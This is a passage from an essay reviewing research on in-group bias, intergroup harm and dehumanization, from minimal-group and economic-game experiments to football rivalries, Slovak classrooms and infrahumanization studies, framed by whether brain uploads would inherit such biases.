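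People gave more to their compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect was $d = 0.22$. National effects ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, or from about 51% to 62% on the measure above. Neither the rule of law nor religion nor the prevalence of disease explained the differences between nations. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, but in Brazil, India and Poland a random half of the participants made decisions with real money, and this made no difference.

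People within a nation differed from each other nearly ten times as much as the nations did. Some of that variation must be noise, since each person made only four decisions about compatriots. Still, if you were choosing whose brain to scan, knowing a person's nationality would help you very little in predicting how biased the upload would be.

The pattern looks less uniform when researchers create new groups. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) assigned 1,850 people to teams based on a task about colours. Participants then repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player could have much more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player was a teammate. Someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would therefore be generous to teammates slightly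 more than half the time.

This effect is far larger than the one Romano and colleagues found, probably in part because each participant had first competed against someone from the other team for a bonus. Because of that competition, the groups also weren't minimal in Tajfel's sense. The bias appeared in every country but varied a lot in size. It was larger where government was less effective and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in more individualistic countries.

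Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also found that generous people discriminated more than selfish people. This seems to contradict Böhm and colleagues, who found that generous Germans and Americans were less parochial. But the result may only reflect a flaw in games like Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's, which make selfish people look impartial. Böhm and colleagues designed their method to avoid this flaw.

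A larger test could settle how much the minimal-group effect varies. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) is a registered plan to compare people's bias towards a meaningless group with their bias towards a cousin and a compatriot. The intended sample is more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations, according to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*.

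People don't prefer their own group in every respect. In *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries*, 12,339 people on average rated Western Europeans as more competent but less warm than their own compatriots.

### Pride or expected favours

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner explained the boys' behaviour with social identity theory. According to *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, a meta-analysis across 18 societies, the theory holds that people get some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. This fits the behaviour of the boys who gave up money to keep their group ahead. The rival explanation, from Yamagishi and Mifune, is that people favour members of their group because they expect someone in the group to return the favour.

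The two theories make different predictions about a partner who doesn't know which group you belong to. If you favour fellow Klee fans out of pride in the group, your partner's ignorance shouldn't matter. But if you favour them because you expect Klee fans to look after each other, you should favour this partner much less, because they don't know you are one.

Nobuhito Jin and Toshio Yamagishi ran this test in 1997, and the bias disappeared when the partner didn't know the giver's group. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, repeated it with 133 Japanese students, this time in all-male or all-female groups. Each student had 100 yen to keep or give, and the experimenters doubled any gift. When both partners knew each other's group, men gave about 14 yen more to insiders than to partners whose group they didn't know, and women gave about 10 yen more. Neither sex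 gave less to outsiders than to unidentified partners.

When the partner didn't know the student's group, the women's bias fell to zero. The men still favoured insiders, even though they no longer expected insiders to be more generous in return. Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted that men would be spiteful towards a rival group of men, but they found no spite. Men who gave more to insiders in this condition also tended to give more to outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that love for one group and hatred of the other go together.

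Other experiments mostly agree with the reciprocity account. *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* describes a game in which 89 participants moved second, after a partner who had cooperated fully. They favoured insiders only if both players knew each other's group. Since the partner had already moved, participants couldn't have been hoping to get anything more from that person. They seem instead to have been protecting their reputation within the group out of habit, even though it couldn't benefit them in this game.

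Romano and colleagues tested reputation more directly. They told participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym and others would stay private. People were more generous in public, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from concern for reputation. However, people expected compatriots to give more, and those with higher expectations also showed more bias.

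So expectations may matter even when nobody is watching. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, looked at this in a game where cheating doesn't pay. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 200 yen. Anyone who chooses B gets 100 yen whatever happens, and a player who chooses A alone gets nothing. If $p$ is the chance that your partner will choose A, then A is the better bet when

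$$200p > 100,$$

that is, when you think your partner is more likely than not to choose it. A selfish player and a generous one should both want to reach the same outcome, so the main obstacle is doubt about the other person.

The 287 Japanese participants believed they had joined a Klee group or a Kandinsky group. They chose A 78% of the time with an insider, 71% with someone unidentified and 66% with an outsider. Their guesses about what the partner would do were almost the same, at 81%, 71% and 67%. How much they cared about insiders' and outsiders' earnings didn't predict their bias. But the researchers asked for the guesses after the choices, so some participants may have made guesses that justified what they had chosen. The researchers didn't expect participants to choose A less often with outsiders than with unidentified partners, and Imagawa and colleagues say this difference may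 be due to chance.

There is evidence for social identity too. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review of four decades of minimal-group experiments, in which the most reliable way to increase bias was to make group membership feel more important, for example by telling people they had chosen their group. But people would also expect more help from members of a group that feels important to them. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that people probably come to identify with a group because its members cooperate, whereas social identity theory assumes that identification comes first.

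Neither theory easily explains the results of Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey's experiments without groups. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) describes the seven experiments, which involved more than 1,400 people in Britain. Participants chose a painting, estimated dots or tossed a coin, and then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's answer or toss. Nobody mentioned groups. In the simplest version of the task, which Ramsey describes in *Group bias and discrimination*, people gave 43.1% more to someone whose result matched their own, even when the result was a coin toss.

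Tajfel's experiments couldn't have revealed this, because everyone in the Klee group had supposedly also given similar answers. Ramsey thinks that noticing a difference may set off a faintly unpleasant signal in the brain, the same kind people get when they name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. He doesn't claim that groups are unimportant. In a study of 25 nations, psychologists at the University of Cologne likewise found that people were more generous to foreigners whose culture seemed similar to their own.

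Expected cooperation probably explains more of the bias than pride does, though the men in the Japanese experiment and the coin-tossers show that it can't explain all of it. This is moderately good news for uploads, because an upload that favoured insiders because it expected outsiders to let it down could find out that they don't, while a taste for its own kind would be harder to change. There is some direct evidence that changing expectations works. Ethical Psychology, a blog, quotes a study in which researchers eliminated children's and adults' bias towards a minimal group by changing whom they expected to work with in future.

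### Where people draw the line

Race looks like a hard case for the view that group boundaries are flexible, because psychologists long believed that people automatically notice a stranger's race, sex and age. It was easy to make people rely less on racial stereotypes. But *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct of an evolved alliance-tracking capacity* reports that Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides were the first to make people sort others by race less, in 2001.

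Kurzban and his colleagues used a method that relies on memory mistakes. Participants watch an argument between people of two races, shown as a series of photographs, each paired with a sentence, then try to remember who said what. If they often attribute one white man's words to another white man, and seldom to a black man, they must have sorted the speakers by race. The researchers had the speakers argue as two racially mixed teams. Participants now confused teammates with each other, and they confused people of the same race less often, especially when the teams wore different colours.

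Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels and colleagues (2014) report that David Johnson and Joseph Cesario saw only a trend in the same direction, and then describe their own replication, which followed a plan registered in advance. FORRT's database of replications lists the Voorspoels study as a success in its entry *Can race be erased?*, because participants sorted people by race less when they had another sign of who was allied with whom.

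The sign of group membership doesn't have to be visible. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, David Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby dressed all the speakers in identical grey shirts, so that only their remarks revealed which of two charity groups they belonged to. Participants' sorting by race fell by almost half when the speakers were men and disappeared when they were women. Sorting by sex did not fall like this, so some categories are harder to weaken than others. The study measured memory errors over a few minutes in a laboratory, and it doesn't show that racism can be ended this way, because participants return to places where race often does predict who sides with whom.

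New teams can also change whom people like. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* mentions experiments in which Jay Van Bavel and his collaborators randomly assigned people to teams of black and white members. Participants showed more positive attitudes toward their own teammates, whatever their race, on an indirect test.

People work out what the groups are for themselves if nobody tells them. In an experiment by Mina Cikara, described in Harvard Magazine's *Why Do Groups Hate?*, participants met two characters who agreed with them equally often and a third whose views were closer to their own. They preferred whichever of the first two sided with the third. In *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations*, 784 people played an online game in which they could zap rivals who got in their way, and they zapped players who looked like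 them less often. When the researchers replaced two plain colours with a continuous range of shades, the bias shrank, but players still divided everyone into two kinds, putting the boundary in different places.

### Children and infants

Children show in-group bias early. In *Mere Membership*, a review of minimal-group experiments, Dunham (2018) argues that children can't have learned a bias towards a group that an experimenter has just invented, so humans must have a strong predisposition to favour whatever group they are in. Telling children that a group is arbitrary doesn't get rid of the bias. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *In-Group Favoritism Is Difficult to Change*, a machine assigned children to colour groups, then the experimenter claimed to have run out of their colour and switched them to the other group. This weakened the children's bias on two of three measures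 but did not remove it.

Young children can be fair as well. In *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, preschoolers in Singapore had to share items between an insider and an outsider. Most gave one to each. When there was a third item they couldn't split, they tended to give it to the insider.

The evidence from infants is much weaker. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues showed babies a puppet-like shape struggling up a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. Almost all of the babies then reached for the helper, including all twelve of the six-month-olds. Many people concluded that humans are born with a rudimentary moral sense. In 2025, the ManyBabies consortium published a repeat of the experiment by 37 laboratories on five continents. It had usable data from 567 infants, and those who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper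 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

That experiment was about helpfulness, so it isn't evidence on whether infants favour their own group. But it is a reason to distrust striking results from a few dozen babies, and to base claims about early bias on older children. Those children have already had several years to learn from the people around them. Dunham's argument rules out that they learned to like this particular group, but they could still have learned that being on a team usually means helping your teammates.

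A general ability to learn might be enough by itself to produce in-group bias. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (2025) describes artificial learning agents that started with no social biases and came to behave as though they had an in-group. If this also happens in more capable systems, AI that was designed rather than copied from a human brain could develop the bias too.

The habit of dividing people into "us" and "them", whether inborn or learned, has turned up in every country where researchers have looked for it. A faithful emulation of an adult would have it too, along with that adult's sense of who counted as "us" on the day of the scan. That sense is plainly learned, and it can change in an afternoon when an experimenter tells people they belong to a group that prefers Klee's paintings.

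## When does favouring one's own group turn into harming others?

Most experiments on in-group bias let people help insiders more than outsiders but give them no way to hurt anybody, so they don't show whether people want to hurt outsiders. Real conflicts don't show this either, because wanting to protect insiders and wanting to hurt outsiders can lead to the same behaviour. A soldier at the front may risk his life to protect the people behind him or to kill the people ahead of him.

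### A game with a harmless way to help

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game to separate the two motives. Players in two groups each receive some money, which they can keep or give away. A harmless pool helps the giver's own group. A harmful pool helps the group just as much but also takes money from the other group. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used a version with three players on each side and €40 per player:

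| Choice | Effect on the chooser | Effect on each teammate | Effect on each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +€40 | 0 | 0 |
| Give to the harmless pool | +€20 | +€20 | 0 |
| Give to the harmful pool | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 |

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara play against Dieter, Eva and Finn. Anna keeps her money, Ben gives to the harmless pool and Clara gives to the harmful pool. On the other side, Dieter and Eva keep their money and Finn gives to the harmless pool. Anna gets 40 + 20 + 20 = €80, while Ben and Clara get 20 + 20 = €40 each. Dieter and Eva get 40 + 20 − 20 = €40 each, and Finn gets 20 − 20 = €0.

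If Clara had chosen the harmless pool, she and her teammates would have earned the same, and each opponent would have had €20 more. So neither greed nor loyalty explains her choice. Unless she misread the rules or picked at random, she wanted the other side to lose money or fall further behind. If all six players chose as she did, they would all go home with nothing, instead of the €60 each would get if they all chose the harmless pool.

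An older version of the game had only the harmful pool, and contributions to it came to about 30%. When Halevy and his colleagues added the harmless pool, contributions to the harmful pool fell to about 6%, and people gave more in total. Most of what had looked like aggression was a wish to help teammates, which the older version allowed only through the harmful pool.

A player who didn't care at all about the opponents would have no reason to prefer either pool, and might choose the harmful one about half the time. The 6% figure is far below that, so most players must have preferred not to hurt strangers on the other side.

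### Groups with real enemies

The players in those experiments had no history with their opponents and no reason to dislike them, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs through fan websites and mailing lists. Fans played in groups of three from the same club. Each group faced three other fans of its own club, of an ordinary competitor, or of the club's arch-rival, such as Schalke for Borussia Dortmund fans.

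Some fans played the game described above. Others played a version that replaced the harmful pool with one that gave €20 to every player on both sides. In that version, players who gave only to their own group were refusing to help the opponents, though helping would have cost them nothing extra.

Weisel and Böhm then ran the same experiment with 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four main parties. Some faced supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that voters of all four saw as morally opposed to them.

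The researchers analysed the choices with logistic regression. Adding up the coefficients for a given situation produces a number $b$, which converts into a share of people by

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}.$$

Among players who gave their money away, this yields roughly the following shares:

| Opponents | Harmed them | Refused them free help |
|---|---|---|
| Football: fans of the same club | 33% | 13% |
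| Football: fans of an ordinary competitor | 22% | 37% |
| Football: fans of the arch-rival | 33% | 67% |
| Politics: supporters of the same party | 11% | 15% |
| Politics: supporters of a natural coalition partner | 11% | 29% |
| Politics: supporters of an opposing main party | 17% | 33% |
| Politics: supporters of the NPD | 49% | 85% |

Football fans in Weisel and Böhm's experiment did more harm than the players in the 2008 experiment, but they harmed fellow fans of their own club as often as fans of the arch-rival, so hatred of a rival doesn't seem to explain the extra harm. Each version of the experiment had only about 44 fans for each type of opponent, so the measured rates of harm are imprecise. Only six of the 395 fans, chosen at random, were paid, which may have made it easier for fans to take money from others.

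Rivalry had a much larger effect on refusals to help than on decisions to harm. Weisel and Böhm suggest several reasons. One is that people judge doing harm more severely than letting it happen. Another is that someone who helps the enemy may lose respect within their own group, while someone who harms the enemy may at least look powerful.

Moral opposition increased both harm and refusals. Even so, about half of the students who gave money while facing NPD supporters took nothing from them. The comparison involves only one, extreme party, so the students may have been objecting to what the NPD stood for rather than to outsiders as such. But the result complicates the case for uploads, because moral conviction is one of the human qualities people would most like an upload to keep.

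### Enjoying a rival's loss

Competition also changes how people react to others' misfortune. The psychologist Mina Cikara writes that people tend to feel empathy when a member of their own group suffers, indifference when the victim is from a neutral out-group, and pleasure, or schadenfreude, when the victim is from a competing one. The review *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* adds that war and extreme dislike can also produce schadenfreude, and mentions that many people in the West welcomed the killing of Osama bin Laden. Someone who feels it may still feel sorry for anyone who isn't a rival, so it doesn't require a sadistic personality.

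In *Us Versus Them*, Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske (2011) looked for this pleasure by scanning the brains of 18 devoted baseball fans (11 Boston Red Sox supporters and 7 New York Yankees supporters) as they watched simple animations of plays. The fans enjoyed seeing the rival team fail, even against a third team, the Baltimore Orioles. When their own team beat the rival, activity increased in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds when people receive rewards themselves.

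About two weeks later, the fans rated how likely they would be to do various things to a supporter of the rival team and to an Orioles supporter, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely). Heckling averaged 7.5 for the rival supporter and 5.2 for the Orioles supporter. Hitting averaged 1.8 and 1.3, so even these fans thought they were unlikely to hit a rival.

For each fan, the researchers subtracted the average rating for the Orioles supporter from the average for the rival supporter. Fans with a larger difference tended to have a stronger response in the ventral striatum ($r = 0.44$). Differences in the brain response therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in the fans' answers ($0.44^2 = 0.19$). With only 18 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.75. The measured correlation is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which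 checks only for a correlation in the predicted direction.

The brain measure also combined three kinds of play, including the favourite team's success. A fan who loves the Red Sox and tolerates the Yankees could therefore score high without feeling any schadenfreude. Cikara and colleagues write that the scans predicted hostility better than the fans' own reports of pleasure did, but the reports' correlation with hostility was 0.37, which is hardly different from the scans' correlation in a sample this small.

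A region associated with reward was more active while the fans watched these plays, which can support their reports that they enjoyed them. But the correlation can't show that the pleasure makes anyone violent, because both the pleasure and the hostile answers may come from caring a lot about baseball. The evidence about violence also came from survey answers, not from observed behaviour. Activity in an old part of the brain doesn't show that a preference is inborn either, because learned preferences, such as supporting the Yankees, also involve the brain.

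### Threat and revenge

People may also harm outsiders because they feel threatened. In experiments by Weisel and Zultan, people who thought their group was under threat contributed more to the conflict, while those who thought they personally were held back and looked after themselves. So a leader who wants people to fight would do better to tell them that their nation is in danger than that they are in danger as individuals.

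People who have been harmed do not always want revenge. Weisel and Böhm describe an experiment in which two groups first played several rounds with only the harmful pool. When the experimenters added the harmless pool, players mostly used that instead, even though their opponents had just been taking their money. Perhaps they understood that the harmful pool had been the opponents' only way to help their own side.

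People are less forgiving when an outsider chooses to treat one of their own badly. *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes an experiment that Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran in Papua New Guinea with two indigenous groups that were not hostile to each other. One player received 10 kina, a good day's wage, and decided how much to share with a second player, who had nothing. A third player received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing the first player, who lost 3 kina for each one spent.

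The experimenters varied which players came from the same group:

| Who belonged to the same group | How severely the third player punished selfishness |
|---|---|
| Punisher and victim, but not the selfish player | Most severely |
| All three | Severely |
| Selfish player and victim, but not the punisher | Much less |
| Selfish player and punisher, but not the victim | Much less |

Punishers mainly protected victims from their own group, and they were harshest when an outsider had treated a member of that group badly. The players who divided the money shared less when the potential punisher came from their own group, because they correctly expected more leniency.

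A feud could start this way without anyone wanting to hurt innocent outsiders. If a man from the hills cheats a man from the river, the river people might punish him harshly. If the hill people think the punishment was excessive, they might want to avenge him. The experiment stopped after one punishment, so it can't show how often this would happen.

The players also applied rules of fairness to outsiders. In all four arrangements, some players shared and some paid to punish selfishness, and punishment increased as the division became more unequal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution made people indifferent or hostile to everyone outside their own group.

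### Hostility that spreads in a classroom

*Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are more likely to harm outsiders after watching someone else do it. The participants were 327 teenagers aged 13 to 15 from the ethnic majority in eastern Slovakia. Their 13 schools were all within five kilometres of a Roma neighbourhood or settlement. Roma are Europe's largest ethnic minority, and violence against them had become more frequent in the region during the previous decade.

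Each teenager and an unknown partner from a distant school received €2 in credit to spend on snacks and stationery. The teenager could give up 20 cents to destroy €1 of the partner's credit. Nobody received the destroyed money, so a selfish player would never do this.

The researchers did not mention ethnicity. They read out a list of 20 possible partners, with either typical majority names or typical Roma names, and each teenager made a decision for both lists. In most cases, three classmates decided one after another and saw each other's choices. These are the shares who destroyed their partner's money:

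| What the teenager had seen | Roma partner | Majority partner |
|---|---|---|
| One classmate, who left the money alone | 19% | 23% |
| One classmate, who destroyed it | 77% | 51% |
| Two classmates, at least one of whom left it alone | 18% | 29% |
| Two classmates, who both destroyed it | 88% | 67% |

Teenagers who went first treated Roma and majority partners about equally, as did those who had seen a classmate act peacefully. Seeing a classmate act destructively increased attacks on Roma partners well above the first players' level, but had almost no effect on attacks on majority partners.

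Each percentage is based on only a few dozen choices, so the exact values could easily be off. Bauer and colleagues estimate that, for second and third players combined, a destructive example had an effect 35 percentage points larger when the partner was Roma. This is strong evidence that hostility spread more easily against Roma in these classrooms, though it concerns one minority in one region.

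The difference could become larger as hostility passes from person to person. Imagine a long line of teenagers in which each sees only the choice of the one before. At the rates for second players, a single destroyer would start an unbroken run of destruction with an average length, counting that first person, of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.77} \approx 4.3 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{1 - 0.51} \approx 2.0,$$

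where 4.3 is the number for Roma partners and 2.0 the number for majority partners. A single peaceful choice would usually end a run for a while, since the next teenager would have only about a one in five chance of starting another.

The example mattered more when the partner was Roma, and Bauer and colleagues suspected this was because the teenagers had weaker rules about how to treat Roma and looked to their classmates for guidance. They asked 204 other teenagers how acceptable most people in their school would consider the destructive choice. A classmate's bad example increased the share who said it would be seen as acceptable by 11 percentage points for a Roma partner and 5 points for a majority partner. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, although it was clearer on some of the study's other measures.

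Other explanations are possible. The teenagers had to go on living with their classmates and may have feared being the odd one out. They also suspected that Roma partners were more likely to destroy their money, so some may have been retaliating for a loss they expected.

Someone who tested an emulation of one of these teenagers alone, or alongside peaceful companions, would probably conclude that it had nothing against Roma.

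### Leaders

The Slovak teenagers followed their peers' example without being told to. Evidence about leaders comes mostly from history, where researchers can't randomly assign who is exposed to a demagogue.

Bauer and colleagues cite a study of the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which found that hate radio increased participation in the killing both in villages that could receive the broadcasts and in neighbouring villages. Another study they cite found that the Nazi movement grew faster in parts of Germany with many civic associations. Both findings suggest that leaders' messages reach more people when listeners pass them on to others they know. The German study also shows that the habit of joining clubs and cooperating with neighbours can help violent movements as well as peaceful ones.

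Bauer and colleagues think this may be why politicians who benefit from conflict often pick on minorities. If hostility to a minority spreads more easily than other kinds of hostility, a leader needs to persuade fewer people directly. Their experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because no player had any authority or anything to gain from the other players' anger.

### From games to war

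The Max Planck Society's *Hostility towards minorities can be contagious* points out that ethnic groups in Bosnia, Liberia and Rwanda suddenly began killing each other after living together in peace for a long time. These outbreaks are compatible with the finding that most people in games avoid hurting outsiders when they can.

War often leaves people no harmless way to help their own group. A soldier usually can't protect his village without shooting at the people attacking it. When the harmful pool was the only one in the game, 58% of Weisel and Böhm's football fans gave their money to it, compared with 23% when they also had a harmless way to help. Without a harmless option, generosity towards insiders can lead people to harm outsiders. When Böhm and colleagues had 193 Dortmund and Schalke fans play the game with only the harmful pool, those who were more generous towards insiders gave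 more to it, and so did those who were more parochial. The two traits, together with age and gender, explained only 12% of the variation in giving.

Mass violence also doesn't need a majority. If 5% of the adults in a town of 10,000 are willing to attack their neighbours, those 500 people can do enormous damage if they are armed and nobody stops them. Böhm and colleagues note that conflicts attract people with extreme dispositions, who also help to start them. Laboratory averages include everyone who signed up for the experiment, so they may understate the hostility of a militia that recruits the people who most want to join.

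The other townspeople matter too, because victims may need someone to hide or warn them. Two-thirds of the football fans who gave money refused to give any to their arch-rivals, even though giving cost them nothing, whereas people who hide a hunted family can be killed for it.

These results can't be used to estimate the risk of war. Taking €20 from a stranger is much easier than killing one, so the games may overestimate how many people would be violent. But they also leave out many things that make violence more likely, such as losing a brother, hearing for months that the other side are vermin, or facing execution for refusing to harm them.

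The games can even fail to detect a division that has recently led to bloodshed. Bauer and colleagues mention a large study in Kenya, carried out after a period of ethnic violence, in which people showed no bias towards their own ethnic group. The result may accurately describe how Kenyans treat one another on an ordinary day, but it gives little idea of what they would do if armed men came to their village and their neighbours began to join them.

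## Must people see victims as less than human to be cruel to them?

Some psychologists and philosophers think that a great deal of cruelty depends on seeing the victim as human. Nazi propagandists called Jews rats and lice, and Hutu propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes and cockroaches. Many people instead conclude from such language that killers can kill because they have stopped seeing their victims as human. On this view, most people have strong inhibitions against hurting other humans, and dehumanization removes those inhibitions. If dehumanization explained all cruelty, anyone who fully understood a victim's mind, including an upload, would find it hard to be cruel to that victim.

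### Emotions, traits and apes

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, sorts the main theories by what people supposedly think their victims lack. For Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues, the missing element is complex emotion. People generally believe that animals feel fear and anger, but that only humans feel guilt, hope or nostalgia. In a typical study, participants rate how strongly their own group and another group feel emotions of both kinds. If $H$ is the average rating for the uniquely human emotions and $A$ the average for those shared with animals, the bias is

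$$D = (H_{\text{in}} - H_{\text{out}}) - (A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}).$$

Someone who thinks their own group feels every emotion more strongly scores zero, because the two differences cancel. A positive score means they deny outsiders the uniquely human emotions in particular. Leyens called this infrahumanization. He wanted to explain everyday bias in Western societies and did not try to explain genocide or torture.

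In 2006, Nick Haslam argued that we liken people to animals when we deny them traits that set humans apart from other species, and to machines when we deny them traits that are typical of humans. When he asked people which traits were of each kind, they picked traits such as civility, rationality and maturity for the first, and warmth, emotional depth and openness for the second. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as a trait that people consider unique to humans but not part of human nature, and curiosity as the reverse.

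In 2015, Nour Kteily and his colleagues asked people more directly, by having them rate how "evolved" they consider the average member of each group. Participants answer on the "Ascent of Man" scale, a slider from 0 to 100 below five silhouettes that range from an ape on all fours to an upright modern human. According to *Blatant Dehumanization of People with Obesity*, which used the scale, the instructions explain that some people "seem no different than lower animals".

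Many participants are willing to rate another group as less human than their own. In *The enemy as animal*, about 500 Israelis gave Palestinians an average of 41, about 40 points below their own group. A quarter of them put the gap at more than 69 points. The study describes the dehumanization as symmetric because Palestinians dehumanized Israelis too. These scores were collected during a war, and *Salience Matters* (2023) reports that a group's rating depends partly on which other groups participants rate alongside it.

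People who rate a group as less human tend to be more hostile towards it. Kteily's team found that Americans who rated Arabs as less evolved were also more willing to endorse discrimination against them. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which dehumanization helped predict violence and unwillingness to help, even after researchers controlled for dislike. Most of these findings are correlations, so they don't show whether seeing people as less human causes the hostility or only helps to justify it.

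### Photographs of homeless people

In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske reported what looked like dehumanization in brain scans of people viewing photographs of various social groups. The medial prefrontal cortex, which becomes more active when people think about other minds, responded less to homeless people and drug addicts than to the participants' own group. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may fail to consider the minds of those they find disgusting, and later suggested that this failure could make torture easier.

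The scans can't establish that much, because the region does more than think about minds. A participant who found the photographs upsetting and tried not to dwell on them might also have shown a weaker response. Over also points out that people often condemn addicts for being greedy and lacking self-control, which are judgements about their minds. Looking at a photograph is also very different from torturing someone.

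In more recent work, Vaes and colleagues describe four experiments that tracked the timing of the brain's response to a stream of human faces with an occasional doll-like face. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, electrical activity in the brain already differed between humans and dolls, whichever group the faces belonged to. A later signal, between 250 and 500 milliseconds, also separated humans from dolls, but in three of the four experiments it did so less sharply for out-group faces. Vaes and colleagues infer that people first detect a mind and only then decide how much of a mind to attribute to it. So even on this account, from defenders of the idea, people recognise outsiders as human before they think less of them.

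### Kind emotions and unkind ones

Leyens thought he had ruled out the possibility that his participants merely liked their own group more, because they attributed to it more of the unpleasant human emotions, such as guilt and remorse, as well as more of the pleasant ones. Over replies that guilt is unpleasant to feel but nice to find in other people, because people who feel guilty tend to apologise and make amends, so saying that your group feels more guilt than another is a compliment to your group.

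She has a similar complaint about Haslam's lists. When people are asked how humans differ from animals, they think of reason and refinement. She predicts that if he had asked how humans differ from angels, they would have named greed, laziness and spite. Those traits are just as human, and people readily see them in outsiders.

Florence Enock, Over and others tested this by adding nasty human qualities to the questionnaires. Enock, Flavell and Tipper (2021) did so for traits in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They found no sign that people considered outsiders less human once good and bad traits were balanced. Further experiments on emotions covered seven pairs of groups, including political and religious ones. Participants attributed more kind emotions to their own group and more unkind ones to the other, whether or not the emotions were unique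 to humans.

*To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this flaw is in older research. The researchers gave 600 people a set of 250 emotion words. Some people rated how uniquely human the emotions are, and others rated how kind a person who often feels them is likely to be. The researchers then used these ratings to check the word lists from 152 earlier studies. In about 80% of the studies, the "human" emotions were also the ones linked to kinder people. In another 16%, they were linked to less kind people.

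To see whether this mattered, they gave 140 right-wing British Christians two of the old word lists, the worst-matched and the best-matched, and asked how strongly Christians and Muslims feel each emotion:

| Word list | Type of emotion | Christians | Muslims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human emotions much kinder | Uniquely human | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| | Shared with animals | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
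| Equally kind | Uniquely human | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| | Shared with animals | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

With the first list, $D$ is 9.6 − 0.7 = 8.9, which looks like clear infrahumanization. With the second, it is 0.3 or 0.4, depending on rounding, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants still thought that Christians felt more of everything. This too could be ordinary favouritism rather than a way of denying Muslims an inner life, because the words on the matched list were, on average, slightly kind.

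One experiment with one pair of groups can't show that the other studies were wrong, and Bunce and colleagues don't claim that it does. But it does mean most of the evidence for infrahumanization can't distinguish it from the in-group bias that people show towards fellow fans of Paul Klee. Research on the effects of dehumanization has the same problem. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) first reproduced an earlier finding that people want harsher punishments for criminals they see as having fewer human traits. Once the researchers accounted for how undesirable the traits were, undesirable traits predicted punishment, rather than a lack of human ones.

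### Nobody humiliates a rat

Over's other objections concern the propaganda itself. People compare both their enemies and themselves to animals. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their flag, and England had a king called Lionheart. Experiments have found that white Americans associate black Americans with apes, but an association isn't a belief that two things are alike, just as a laboratory rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.

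Propagandists also accuse their victims of things no animal could do. In a 1939 tract, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Over thinks that an animal name is just an efficient insult. "Enemy" conveys that a group is dangerous, while "louse" adds that its members are dirty, lowly and all the same. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) supports her, as its title indicates.

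People don't always harm creatures they rank low in the order of nature. Parents adore their babies, who lack refinement and rationality. Hitler loved his dogs, and in Britain a leading animal charity collects far more in donations than the best-known charity for homeless people.

The philosopher Kate Manne makes probably the most troubling argument of this kind, that some cruelty makes sense only if the victim can feel shame, grieve and understand a threat. Torturers force people to simulate sex acts, make them watch others die, and kill someone in public as a warning to the rest. People who want to be rid of rats just poison them. Manne's example of the motive behind such violence is Elliot Rodger, who killed people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for preferring other men. He knew that women could think, love and choose, and he was enraged that they hadn't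 chosen him.

Her argument shows only that some cruelty requires the perpetrator to recognise that the victim has a human mind. A mine owner who lets his workers suffocate to avoid paying for a ventilation shaft, for example, needn't think about their minds.

### The defenders reply

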